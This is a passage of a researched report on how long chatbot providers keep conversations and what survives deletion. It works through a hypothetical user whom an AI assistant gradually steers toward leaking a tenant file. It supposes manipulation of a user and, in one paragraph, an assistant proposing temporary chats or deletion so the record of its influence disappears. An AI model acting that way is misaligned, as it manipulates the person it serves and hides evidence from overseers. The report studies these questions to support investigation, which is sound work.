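| Replika, April 2026 | As long as the account exists | The whole history goes with the account; no deadline stated | Not stated | None stated | Not stated |

### When an employer provides the assistant

Ruth works in an office and first used the assistant for a spreadsheet, so her employer, the housing association, might well have provided the account. If so, the association would have a say in how long the conversations are kept.

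At OpenAI, an organisation's retention policy can remove saved chats that the user has not deleted. If the association had set a period of 90 days, the conversations from before April would have gone by 1 July, and Ruth could not have kept them in the account. OpenAI says some temporary files in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, can expire after 48 hours unless the organisation has set another period. The spreadsheet from January might have been deleted after two days, while the conversation about it remained for months.

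An employer may also be able to see chats that the employee can't reopen. OpenAI offers eligible Enterprise customers a Compliance API, which lets an organisation's own software collect staff conversations. Temporary chats remain available through it for 30 days, even if the organisation has chosen a different period for everything else. If the association had collected Ruth's chat of 20 June that way, OpenAI's deletion in July wouldn't have affected the association's copy.

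Anthropic's business plans work similarly. In June 2026, its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gave a 30-day limit for incognito chats unless Anthropic had flagged them. By November, Anthropic described 30 days as the default, which Enterprise customers could lengthen through their own retention setting. An organisation's account owners can also export its incognito chats. So an incognito chat on a work account could last longer than one on a personal account, and Ruth's employer could read it even when she couldn't.

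According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot’s Temporary Chat* (2025), a temporary Copilot chat on a Microsoft work account disappears from the user's view as soon as it ends, but Microsoft 365 still captures audit events, which are log entries about the interactions. The association might be able to use these entries to establish that Ruth had used a temporary chat on 20 June.

The association could also have used an assistant that another company had built on one of Anthropic's models. Such companies send each message to Anthropic through its API, which connects their software to the model, and pass the reply back to the user. For API customers, Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days of receiving or generating them, unless it has agreed otherwise or must keep them for legal or policy reasons. The older rules set this period at 28 days for business customers. Some customers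 have an agreement under which Anthropic stores nothing. They were the ones affected when Anthropic made 30-day retention compulsory for its strongest models from 9 June 2026.

The belief about 30 days is roughly right here. On 1 July, Anthropic would have at most Ruth's messages from June. Whether her messages from January to May still existed would depend on the company that built the assistant and on its agreement with the housing association.

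## When the record of a months-long relationship is complete

On 1 July one provider might hold all six months of Ruth's conversations and another only June's. How much survives depends on the length of the steering (L), the retention period (W) and the discovery delay (D), all in days. For Ruth, L is 180. If her sister hears about the tenant file two weeks after Ruth sent it and gets the provider to preserve everything that day, D is 14.

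### Counting from the day of writing

Under a write clock, the provider deletes each message when it is W days old. Counting from Ruth's first conversation, the steering ends on day L and someone preserves the record on day L + D. By then the provider has deleted everything from before day L + D − W, so the surviving text covers the W − D days up to day L.

There are two limits on this. The surviving text can't cover more days than the steering lasted, so when W − D is larger than L, the answer is L. It also can't cover fewer than zero days, so when D reaches W, nothing is left. Dividing by L gives the share of the steering that survives:

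surviving share = max(0, min(L, W − D)) / L

With L at 180 and W at 30, someone who acts on 30 June saves 30 days of text, or 17%. Waiting 14 days leaves 16 days, or 9%, and waiting 30 days leaves nothing. With each day of delay, the provider deletes the oldest remaining day of text. Ruth's sister, acting on 14 July, would save the second half of June, but the provider would already have deleted the complaint about the manager and the suggestion about keeping copies.

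These are upper limits wherever a provider promises to keep text for "up to" 30 days, because it may delete sooner. The formula also counts days, and people don't write the same amount every day. If Ruth wrote far more in June than in January, the last 30 days would contain more than 17% of her messages. But the logs that Moore and colleagues collected suggest that people often write more early on. Of the 19 participants, 14 supplied more than one conversation, and 12 of those had their longest in the first half of their history. One participant's longest conversation had 5,067 messages and was among the first few of 323, so a provider that kept only the last month would probably have deleted it.

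### Shorter steering and longer retention

The table applies the formula to the six lengths of steering from the human cases and the experiments. It counts Google's 18-month default as 548 days.

| Length of steering | W = 30, D = 0 | W = 30, D = 14 | W = 30, D = 30 | W = 548, D = 0 | W = 548, D = 365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 days | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
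| 30 days | 100% | 53% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 90 days | 33% | 18% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 days | 17% | 9% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 730 days | 4% | 2% | 0% | 75% | 25% |

When steering is brief, the completeness of the record depends mostly on how soon someone discovers the steering. If the provider deletes each conversation 30 days after it is written, anyone who acts within 16 days of the last conversation can save the full record of a two-week case. Over the following two weeks, all of it is deleted. When steering lasts longer than the retention period W, even someone who acts as soon as it ends can't save the full record, because the provider has deleted the first conversations before the last ones take place.

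An 18-month purge is much better for Ruth's case. Her record would stay complete for about a year after she sent the file, until the beginning of July the following year. The logs would then be deleted one day at a time, oldest first, until the end of December. If discovery took about 18 months, as it did in the Wei case, little or none of the record would remain.

Some relationships with chatbots last longer than 18 months. The 11 dated histories in the study by Moore and colleagues span 346 to 1,006 days. Seven are longer than 548 days, or about 18 months, so an 18-month purge would have removed the beginning of each of those seven even if someone had preserved the log on the day of its last message. The spans run from the first dated message to the last and may include months of ordinary use before anything went wrong, but an investigator would want those months too, for comparison.

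Providers can hold the complete record of a relationship. *RealCompanion* (2026) took its conversations directly from the working database of a companion app. Each person's history ran from their first message to their last, over 36 to 120 days. If the app had deleted each message 30 days after it was written, then by the last message it would have had 83% of the shortest history and 25% of the longest.

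### Counting from deletion

A saved chat that Ruth never deletes lasts as long as the provider keeps saved chats, which at some companies is indefinitely. If she panics on 30 June and deletes everything, the deletion period starts at the same time for all 180 days of chats. With W at 30, the record is complete if D is under 30 and empty after that, whatever the value of L. Again, this is the best case, since the provider may erase the chats sooner.

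If Ruth deletes each conversation on the evening she has it, the delete clock starts on the day of writing, just as a write clock does. The shares are then 17%, 9% and nothing, as before, even though all these conversations were saved chats. Waiting a week to delete each chat makes only a small difference. The provider then erases it 37 days after she wrote it, and someone who acts on 30 June saves 21%.

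An employer can delete a saved history too. On its Enterprise plan, Anthropic keeps data indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit, which can be as short as 30 days. Saving a shorter limit immediately schedules everything older for permanent deletion, and a daily process then removes it. If the housing association had cut its limit to 30 days on 1 July, perhaps to protect its tenants' privacy after the leak, it would have scheduled Ruth's conversations from January to May for deletion that day. The W in the formula therefore has to be the shortest limit applied before the record was safe, even if a longer one was in force when Ruth wrote her messages.

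Most people who delete chats probably delete a few here and there. If a user has 200 conversations, and each independently has a 99% chance of still existing when someone looks, only two will be missing on average. But the chance that all 200 still exist is 0.99^200, or about 13%. For a 95% chance of a complete record, each conversation would need a 99.97% chance of surviving.

Two hundred conversations per person is realistic. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, who had about 162 conversations each. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied 300 people in the United States and Europe who had used ChatGPT for about two years on average and had 461 conversations each. They accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, so their average is higher than ordinary users'.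 With 461 conversations, the chance of a complete record drops to 1%.

Even two missing conversations out of 200 could matter. Karnam and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether users had followed ChatGPT's suggestions about where to take the conversation. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, users followed at least one suggestion in almost half of their conversations. Most of these suggestions must have been trivial, but a missing conversation still has a fair chance of containing a step that the assistant proposed and the user took.

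The 13% figure assumes that each deletion is independent of the others, but people often delete in batches. If the 200 conversations fall into 20 groups of ten, and the user keeps or deletes each group as a whole, with a 99% chance of keeping it, the chance that everything survives rises to 82%. The average loss is still two conversations, but any loss that does occur is at least ten, perhaps a whole fortnight's worth. If the user chose the batch for what it contained, the loss is worse than its size suggests.

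### What an early alarm saves

Someone may become worried before the steering ends. Ruth's sister might notice on day 120, which is 1 May, that Ruth no longer decides anything without the assistant, and persuade the provider to stop deleting. With a 30-day write clock, the provider still has everything since day 90, and it keeps whatever Ruth writes from then on. By the end of June the record covers days 90 to 180, half of the steering. If nobody had acted until the last day, the record would have covered only 17% of it.

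Even with the early alarm, the saved text starts on day 90, which is 1 April, so everything from January to March is gone. In general, an alarm on day A saves the text from day A − W onwards, so the record can be complete only if the alarm comes within W days of first contact. For Ruth, that means by the end of January, when she was asking about spreadsheets and nobody had any reason to worry.

How much of the record survives also depends on whether the provider stops deleting or only makes one copy. If it copied Ruth's account on day 120 and then resumed normal deletion, and someone preserved the account again two weeks after she sent the file, the two copies would cover days 90 to 120 and days 164 to 180. That is 46 of the 180 days, or 26%, with a gap of more than six weeks. May's advice about keeping copies would probably fall in the gap.

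A legal hold preserves more than a provider's own safety systems do because it stops routine deletion altogether. Anthropic keeps a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as breaking the usage rules, but the conversations before and after it stay on their ordinary deletion schedule. When steering is gradual, there may be nothing to flag until the end, and the earlier conversations may already be deleted by then.

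### Records in several places

The arithmetic so far depends on all the conversations being in one account and on whoever preserves them knowing which account it is. A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 shows how that can fail. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company's automated system had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. After human review, OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police. The attacker had also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name was public, even though it has a system for catching banned users who return.

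*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the first alarm came eight months before the shooting and that the attacker opened the second account after the ban. The alarm concerned the user's own violent messages, so this isn't evidence that ChatGPT steered anyone. It does show that the discovery delay can differ between one person's accounts. Even a complete copy of the first account made in June could not have included later conversations in the second. OpenAI gave the second account to the police, but finding it depended on someone naming the attacker.

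Ruth might use one assistant at work and another on her phone, alternating between them day by day. If the first kept saved chats indefinitely and the second ran on a 30-day write clock, then on 30 June the first would hold 90 conversations and the second 15, together 58% of the total. This loss is hard to spot because someone who knew only about the first assistant would find conversations at regular intervals from January to June, and would probably take them for the whole relationship.

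Ruth might not know the retention rules herself. If she uses Gemini through a work or school account, an administrator controls the settings, and she may be unable to see how long her chats are kept. Google also lets users import chats from other companies' assistants and saves them with the rest of their Gemini activity, so a conversation that Ruth deleted elsewhere could survive there if she had imported it first.

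If Ruth used Gemini without logging in, Google would not associate those conversations with her account. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) tests one alternative, grouping conversations in WildChat, a public collection, by a scrambled version of the network address they came from. It describes this as far less reliable than the logins and cookies available for another dataset. Because several people can share an address, the researchers discarded any address that had more than 161 conversations or appeared in too many countries, states or languages, removing 677,000 conversations in all. This filter would have removed Ruth's 180 conversations if they had all come from one address, on the suspicion that several people were sharing it.

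Ruth could also avoid providers by downloading a model and running it on her own computer. No provider would have a copy, and she would decide how long to keep the record. It might stay on her disk for ten years. She could also delete it without a 30-day wait, or rewrite the assistant's replies, and an investigator would have no second copy to check them against.

### What a transcript leaves out

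A transcript can be incomplete even when the account still contains every conversation. Moore and colleagues report that ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree. When a user edits an earlier message or asks for a new reply, a new branch starts and the old one stays in the file. They had to choose one branch to get a readable transcript. They also left out messages marked as hidden, which the user never sees but which can influence the reply. If Ruth had reworded a question about her manager four times until the assistant agreed with her, a transcript made this way would show one question and one sympathetic answer, as though the assistant had taken her side at once.

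Eight of the 19 participants supplied their logs only as PDF or Word files, and none of those eight histories has usable dates. Five of the eight consist of a single conversation. ChatGPT's own export includes dates and the name of the model, but it probably can't include chats that the user deleted long before requesting it, so the earliest conversation in an export may not be the user's first.

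Speech is harder to preserve than text. Google saves recordings and transcripts of spoken Gemini conversations when the user has activity saving turned on. A transcript alone would lose the tone of voice and anything Ruth showed the assistant through her camera or by sharing her screen. This loss could matter more in cases of attachment than in others. Karnam and colleagues found that people treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of exchanges in audio conversations, compared with 13.7% elsewhere.

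### The exact conditions

A complete record of steering that ended on day L exists on day L + D only if all of the following are true:

- Every message on a write clock is less than W days old when someone preserves it. If the whole relationship was on that clock, W must be at least L + D. If an alarm on day A stopped deletion early, W must be at least A.
- Neither the user, an administrator nor an automatic purge has removed any saved conversation, or the provider has not yet erased those that were removed.
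- Whoever preserves the record knows about every account, provider and device, and can show that the same person used them all.
- The copy includes both sides of every branch, with attachments, speech, dates and model versions.

A single missing conversation makes Ruth's record incomplete. If she was using ChatGPT, her temporary chat of 10 March was gone almost twelve weeks before she sent the file, so nobody could have assembled a complete record on 30 June.

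## Why deleted conversations may differ from those kept

In the worked example, Ruth deleted the February complaint about her manager and the May chat about keeping copies. These two conversations make up about 1% of the roughly 180 she had saved, but an investigator would want to read them more than almost any of the others.

Selective deletion is the loss of records for reasons related to their content, so the remaining records do not represent the whole. Researchers can't detect it by counting days and conversations. The fullest public argument about whether it happens with chatbots comes from a copyright lawsuit in which a court made OpenAI keep chats its users had deleted.

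### Random and selective loss

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether an item is lost. Data are missing completely at random if every item has the same chance of disappearing. They are, confusingly, called missing at random if that chance depends only on things an investigator can still see. Suppose people on a free plan delete more chats than paying customers do, but within each plan the content of a chat doesn't affect whether it is deleted. An investigator who knows which plan each chat came from can correct for this by giving the free users' surviving chats more weight. This correction needs some surviving chats in each group, so it can't make up for the loss of January's chats if a 30-day write clock has deleted them all.

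Data are missing not at random if the chance of loss depends on the missing content itself, even among items that look the same from outside. Ruth may have two chats of equal length from the same evening and delete the one that embarrasses her. In symbols, with v for the visible features of a chat and c for its content, data are missing at random when

P(deleted | v, c) = P(deleted | v)

and not at random when that equation fails. The surviving chats can't show whether it fails, because testing it requires the content of the deleted ones.

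Suppose a user has 200 conversations, five of which show how the assistant influenced her. If she deletes four at random, there is a 90% chance that all five survive. If she deletes the four she would least like anyone to read, and all four are among those five, she keeps 98% of her conversations but only 20% of the evidence. Random deletion would remove four of the five about once in 13 million tries.

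A low deletion rate protects a study of millions of people fairly well, but gives almost no protection to an investigation of one person. If users delete 2% of all chats and 4% of the relevant ones, statistics based on the remaining chats hardly change. For more than half of the relevant chats to be lost, users would have to delete them over 25 times as often as the average chat.

### The order to keep deleted chats

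The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train their models, and other news organisations later joined. The plaintiffs also claim that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its replies, which makes users' chats evidence. In January 2025 they asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting any chats. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused at first to make OpenAI preserve them all and told the two sides to keep talking.

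On 13 May she changed course and directed OpenAI to preserve and set aside all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*). This unusually large legal hold applied to ordinary consumer accounts, small-team accounts and most business traffic through OpenAI's API, but not to the Enterprise and Edu plans.

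At a hearing in January, Judge Wang explained her worry by imagining someone who has found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete all their searches. Three days after the preservation order, Wang (2025) quoted that passage in *Order* and refused to reconsider. She wrote that OpenAI's position assumed the deleted chats did not differ materially from the kept ones, and that the company had not addressed her example. The user in her example deletes chats because of what they contain, after news of the lawsuit has made the contents risky.

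OpenAI (2025) replied in a brief of 23 May that the news organisations had not found any outside user who obtained their articles this way, let alone one who then deleted the chats. The organisations estimated that 0.006% of the conversations might be relevant, a figure OpenAI thought too high. OpenAI already held tens of billions of chats that the organisations had not begun to analyse. It cited a case against TikTok in which a judge saw no basis for inferring that deleted data differed materially from a sample of what remained. OpenAI also said that keeping everything would take months of engineering and override the wishes of people who use ChatGPT for household budgets, wedding vows and business plans.

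The argument about small numbers is strong if a court wants to know how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles, because modest selective deletion would barely change that rate. It is weaker if individual cases matter, because the proposed search covered more than 60 billion records, and 0.006% of 60 billion is 3.6 million.

OpenAI called it "entirely speculative" that deleted chats differ from kept ones, yet it also maintained that privacy interests are strongest in the chats people choose to delete, because deletion keeps their most intimate questions confidential. Both claims can be true in a copyright case, since a chat about someone's marriage needn't contain a newspaper article. But intimacy is one of the first things an investigator of gradual steering would look for. If OpenAI is right about why people delete chats, the deleted ones do differ in a way that matters for a case like Ruth's.

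At a hearing on 27 May, Judge Wang said that the order was "not forever" and that nobody would make the data public, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). On 3 June, OpenAI took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing that no evidence in the record supported the order. Stein rejected the challenge on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That inference was enough to justify keeping the chats, but a judge can draw it without any count of such chats, so it doesn't establish what was in them.

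OpenAI's ongoing duty under the preservation order ended as of 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the data it had set aside by then. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) notes an exception for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and a continuing duty to preserve the outputs of certain accounts that the two sides had agreed on. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that the remaining data dates from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team can open it, and only to meet legal obligations.

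If Ruth's six months had fallen in 2025 and she had used a personal ChatGPT account, the hold would have covered some of her conversations but not others. Her temporary chat from March would have been erased more than a month before the order. The order came a week before OpenAI's 20 May deadline for erasing the February chat, so it might have preserved that one. It should certainly have preserved the chat she deleted in June. If she lived in Britain, though, the October agreement would have released OpenAI from keeping any of them.

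### Comparing deleted chats with kept ones

When she refused to reconsider, Judge Wang encouraged both sides to propose a way to find out whether the chats marked for deletion differed from the rest. OpenAI offered two random, anonymised samples, one representing the chats it normally keeps and the other representing those chats mixed with the ones it normally deletes. The news organisations turned down the offer.

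Mixing deleted chats with kept ones would have made a difference between them hard to see. Suppose 2% of chats are deleted, 0.006% of kept chats are relevant, and relevant chats are ten times as common among the deleted ones. The 2% and the factor of ten are invented. OpenAI has told the news organisations what share of chats users delete, but the figure isn't in the public filings. A sample of one million kept chats would then contain about 60 relevant ones, and a mixed sample of the same size about 71. Counts of that size vary by about eight in either direction by chance, so a gap of 11 would be weak evidence of a difference. A separate sample of one million deleted chats would contain about 600 relevant ones.

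Mixed samples can work if they are big enough. With 20 million chats in each, the expected counts would be about 1,200 and 1,416, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain. Sampling the deleted chats separately would answer the question with far less text, and so would intrude far less on the people who deleted them.

The court eventually ordered a comparison. The news organisations, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), say OpenAI searched an extended set of recent logs for it, but the result is redacted in the public copy of their account.

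A direct comparison of deleted and kept chatbot conversations exists, but its result is redacted, so outsiders can't read it. The redaction doesn't indicate what the result was, because the parties redact a great deal in this case, including figures for cost and staff time. Even if the court unsealed the result, it would cover only newspaper text and might not apply to other chats. Users might delete chats containing articles at the ordinary rate but delete chats about their marriages at ten times that rate.

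### Kept but hard to search

The lawsuit also revealed how OpenAI stores chats. The company first puts them in searchable tables that cover about 30 days and include chats marked for deletion. After that, it either deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. OpenAI has to find and unpack the compressed files before it can search them.

In May 2025 OpenAI told the court that it could run simple text queries, a few sentences long, on the last 30 days of ChatGPT conversations, but not on older records, which it stored elsewhere. It said that unpacking those records would be expensive, and that even then it would have no feasible way to find every relevant conversation. Its engineer Vincent Monaco later estimated that removing identifying details from a sample of 20 million chats would take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of their time on it. OpenAI also pointed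 to a music publishers' case against Anthropic, involving nearly a million records, in which a judge refused a search of six months of prompts and replies as too burdensome.

This may not be a problem for someone investigating Ruth, because anyone with access to her account can open a saved chat from January in her history without searching OpenAI's storage. It is a problem for an investigator who knows what happened but not to whom. The housing association, for example, might want to know whether the assistant had mentioned the same outside address to other people. In early July, a text query for that address could find the chats from June, but OpenAI would have to unpack a very large archive before it could search the chats from February, even though it had deleted none of them.

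Unlike an address, which has a fixed spelling, gradual steering usually has no phrase to search for, since "he's being unfair to you" also appears in many harmless chats. A provider may therefore keep a conversation for years but be able to find it by its content for only about a month.

### The motion for sanctions

On 9 July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI over its handling of the logs. They allege that OpenAI misled the court for two years about its ability to search them. According to the motion, OpenAI had already built search tools for its own tests, and by June 2023 it had assembled 78 million chats with identifying details removed. They also accuse OpenAI of compressing tens of billions of chats on at least 24 occasions after the lawsuit began, and of deleting billions more, some after the order of 13 May.

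Some of the allegations concern the sample of chats that much of the case now depends on. The news organisations first asked for 120 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024, then accepted 20 million. OpenAI wanted to search those itself and hand over only part of them, but Judge Stein upheld an order for the full set in January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports. By the news organisations' account, OpenAI had let more than a million of the selected chats be deleted before it produced the sample, and had substituted others. It replaced another 731,402 chats because of a processing error, which is 3.7% of the sample, although the motion elsewhere gives the figure as 5%. The news organisations argue that the substitutions left too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched live web pages, which they need to show that it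 drew on their current articles.

If a processing error caused the loss, the loss could be selective without any user choosing what to delete, because a program could fail more often on one kind of chat than on another. In Ruth's case, a system that handled long conversations or attachments badly could lose the important ones even if nobody wanted to hide them.

Removing identifying details can also remove the information that matters most. The news organisations count more than 19 billion redactions in OpenAI's first version of the sample, made with an AI tool, and quote Judge Wang as calling the result unusable. She put the number at over a thousand redactions per chat. The second version had fewer, but the news organisations complain that it still hides many of their own names and web domains. A similar tool applied to Ruth's chats would probably remove her manager's name, her sister's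 name and the outside address, while keeping the expressions of sympathy.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the accusations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In mid-August the company asked the court to reject the motion, arguing that it had neither violated the preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). OpenAI accuses the news organisations of trying to avoid having to prove their case, and defends what it spent on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*).

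In March 2026, Judge Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions and, in the same order, told OpenAI to hand over 88 million more chats (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). On 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a decision on the main copyright questions, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). No ruling on the July motion had been reported by then, so the allegations remain untested.

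### What usage studies leave out

Studies of chatbot use are rarely designed to measure deletion, and they mostly describe conversations that people were willing to keep or share. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, excluded people who had opted out of letting the company train models on their messages. That choice may depend on content, since someone who tells a chatbot about an affair has more reason to opt out than someone who asks it for recipes.

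A study that samples stored chats can include a deleted chat only if it takes the sample before the provider erases that chat. A sample taken the day after the conversations would miss few of them, while one taken a year later would miss everything users had deleted in the meantime. The rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues used for their year-long comparison may have a similar gap, since people may not rate chats they would rather forget.

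Donated histories have a second filter, because people who hand over a history know that a stranger may read it and can delete parts of it first. Karnam and colleagues studied ChatGPT histories donated by users, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* did too. The participants in the study by Moore and colleagues may have had the opposite motive, because people who report harm have reason to keep the worst conversations.

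Deletion could bias these studies in either direction. If people delete what embarrasses them, the studies make intimate or troubling conversations seem rarer than they are. But many people probably delete chats to clear clutter. Someone who deletes old questions about spreadsheets and keeps long talks about her life leaves a record that makes her use look more personal than it was. No published count of deleted chats by topic shows which habit is more common.

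### Why someone might delete the important chats

Shame is the most obvious reason people might delete some conversations and keep others. When Ruth reread her February complaint in April, she may have thought it petty, and she may also have disliked how much she had come to depend on the assistant's opinion. The evidence that people delete out of shame is thin. OpenAI's claim that deletion protects people's most intimate questions fits the idea, but the company was arguing its side of a lawsuit, and someone may delete a medical question for privacy without being ashamed of it.

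There is slightly more evidence for secrecy, meaning deletion to keep something from a particular reader such as an employer, a partner or a court. Judge Wang's user and Judge Stein's inference both concern this motive, though neither judge was describing an observed person. The one real customer in the case, a company called Spark Innovations, asked to join the lawsuit in May 2025 to object to OpenAI keeping its trade secrets. Its objection had nothing to do with steering.

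The publicity around the order may also have changed how people used and deleted chats. From May 2025, anyone who followed the news knew that deleting a ChatGPT conversation no longer guaranteed its removal. Some may have stopped bothering to delete, and others may have moved sensitive conversations to another service. The chats from April to September 2025 are the largest known collection of deleted conversations, but they may be a poor guide to what people delete when they believe deletion works.

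The suggestion to delete could also come from the assistant, even with no bad intent. If Ruth pasted some tenants' names into a chat, the assistant might reasonably advise her to delete it afterwards to protect their privacy, and she would then remove the conversation that best showed what she was doing with the file. In a case of cultivation, the assistant could propose a temporary chat from the start, so that she would have nothing to delete later. The copyright dispute provides no evidence on this, because both sides treat deletion as the user's own idea, and the experiments on attachment and scams weren't designed to test it. Nobody has measured this possibility, but it would be easy to do, since an experiment would only have to count how many participants followed the advice.

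Attachment works against all three. A person who thinks of an assistant as a friend may keep everything, as people keep letters. Or she could save the affectionate chats and delete those in which she had doubts. Her history would then show a warmer and steadier relationship than the one she had.

### When a court may assume the worst

In civil cases, US federal courts can sometimes presume that a lost electronic record was unfavourable to the party that lost it. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have preserved such a record, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and lost it for good. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge may presume that the record was unfavourable, or tell the jury that it may or must do so, only after finding that the party acted with intent to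 deprive the other side of the information.

OpenAI and the news organisations disagree about nearly every element. OpenAI says it told the Times in February 2024 that it would keep following its usual deletion policies, and that the Times did not object until December. Such openness is hard to reconcile with a plan to destroy evidence. The news organisations reply that the duty to preserve began with the lawsuit in December 2023, that they reminded OpenAI of it in writing a month later, and that OpenAI's statements about what it could search reveal its intent. They cite a 2025 appeals court decision under which they need only show that intent is more likely than not.

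A user's own deletion seldom meets these conditions. When Ruth deleted the February chat in April, there was no lawsuit and no reason to expect one, so she had no duty to keep it. Whether she had a duty to keep the chat she deleted on 25 June is less clear. If the housing association sued her over the file, it could argue that she was already planning to copy it and expected trouble, but it would need to prove that with evidence other than the missing chat. If she deleted her whole history after a letter from the association's lawyers, a court could well presume that the deleted chats were unfavourable to her.

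Suppose instead that Ruth sued the provider, claiming that its assistant had steered her. The provider would have erased the February chat at her request, before it knew of any claim. It would be hard to call that a failure to take reasonable steps, let alone an attempt to deprive her of evidence. In a case that OpenAI cites, a court declined to punish TikTok for keeping to a two-week retention period during the lawsuit, given the cost of changing it, the privacy risks and TikTok's offer of a sample. A letter from Ruth's lawyer would change the provider's duties from then on, and OpenAI told the court in 2025 that it was willing to preserve particular accounts if given evidence that they were relevant. To save the February chat, the letter would have had to arrive by 20 May at the latest, almost six weeks before Ruth sent the file.

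## What remains after a conversation is deleted

A letter from Ruth's lawyers in July would come too late to save the February chat about her manager, but some information about it might survive elsewhere. The assistant's stored memory might include her low opinion of him, or she might have sent her sister a screenshot. A residual trace is information about a conversation that outlasts its deletion. It helps an investigator only if it contains something relevant, still exists when they look, and can be linked to Ruth.

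### Flagged chats and safety scores

The longest retention periods apply to chats that a provider's automated systems flag. Under Anthropic's consumer rules as of July 2026, the company may keep the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven. Suppose Ruth used Claude and asked it on 29 June how to send the tenant file without the association noticing. If a classifier flagged this as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic could keep her messages and Claude's replies for up to two years, even if she deleted the chat that night. In these rules, Anthropic doesn't say whether flagged text stays linked to the account, but it presumably does, because the company couldn't otherwise warn or ban the user.

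Once the text is gone, Anthropic may keep the score for about five more years. A score can show that a program rated a chat as a likely breach, but not whether Ruth or the assistant suggested sending the file. The seven-year period covers only flagged chats, and nothing Ruth wrote between January and April was likely to be flagged. Years later, a single score from June could therefore wrongly suggest that the trouble started that month.

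Anthropic has a separate retention period for feedback. It keeps the data associated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating for five years. If Ruth had approved the reply that called her manager unfair, the data might well outlast the chat. That would be lucky for an investigator, who could also see that she liked the reply.

### Copies without a name

Some copies keep the words of a conversation but lose the link to its author. As of August 2026, for example, Google keeps chats for up to three years if its human reviewers have read them. It also keeps related data, such as the language, device type and location information.

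Ruth's February chat would probably mention a housing association, a manager and a sister, so a colleague who read it might recognise her. In TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree*, the lawyer Phil James warns that redacting names can leave people identifiable. But an investigator would first have to find the chat, and Google would have no account to look it up by.

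A user can create such a copy by accident. If someone who had turned off the Keep Activity setting sent feedback in August, such as a complaint about a bad answer, Google also collected up to the last 24 hours of her chats. Google usually kept chats for 72 hours, but if its staff reviewed any of the collected ones, it could keep those for up to three years, disconnected from her account.

Google also keeps some information, including how often a user uses the Gemini apps, until she deletes her whole Google account. Google doesn't specify how detailed this information is. If it includes dates, then even after all Ruth's chats are gone, it could show that her use rose from twice a week to every evening. If she used Gemini with other Google services, they may also have saved activity, which deleting her Gemini history doesn't remove.

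The de-identified copies that Anthropic keeps for training have the same weakness as Google's reviewed chats. Deleting a chat also doesn't remove it from any model Anthropic has already trained on it, or from a training run already under way. An investigator can't look Ruth up in a trained model, because it has no index of who wrote what.

### What an assistant's memory still contains

Stored memory is more promising because it belongs to one user and is meant to keep facts for later conversations. If Ruth deleted the February chat but the assistant had already noted that she distrusted her manager, the note might survive. Several experiments published in 2026 tested how much survives this way.

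Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, gave an assistant an invented secret code, had the memory system write a summary, and then deleted the original message. To rule out guessing, they put a matching assistant through the same steps without giving it the code. When asked one direct question, their main test model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, produced the deleted code in about two thirds of cases, while the matching assistant never produced it.

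The summary in this test was a word-for-word copy of the messages, so it's unsurprising that the code survived. In another test, no complete copy remained, only the code's three parts in separate notes and a public rule for joining them. Three models still reconstructed the code exactly in 62–99% of cases. When the researchers removed or rebuilt every summary that had drawn on the deleted message, the model never recovered the code.

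In *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, Saleh and colleagues also checked whether a recovered code could get back into memory. In the main test, the system stored the code again in 73.5% of cases. Questioning Ruth's assistant about a deleted chat might therefore cause it to save the answer in its memory, where it would look like something she had told it. An investigator should copy the memory before asking the assistant anything.

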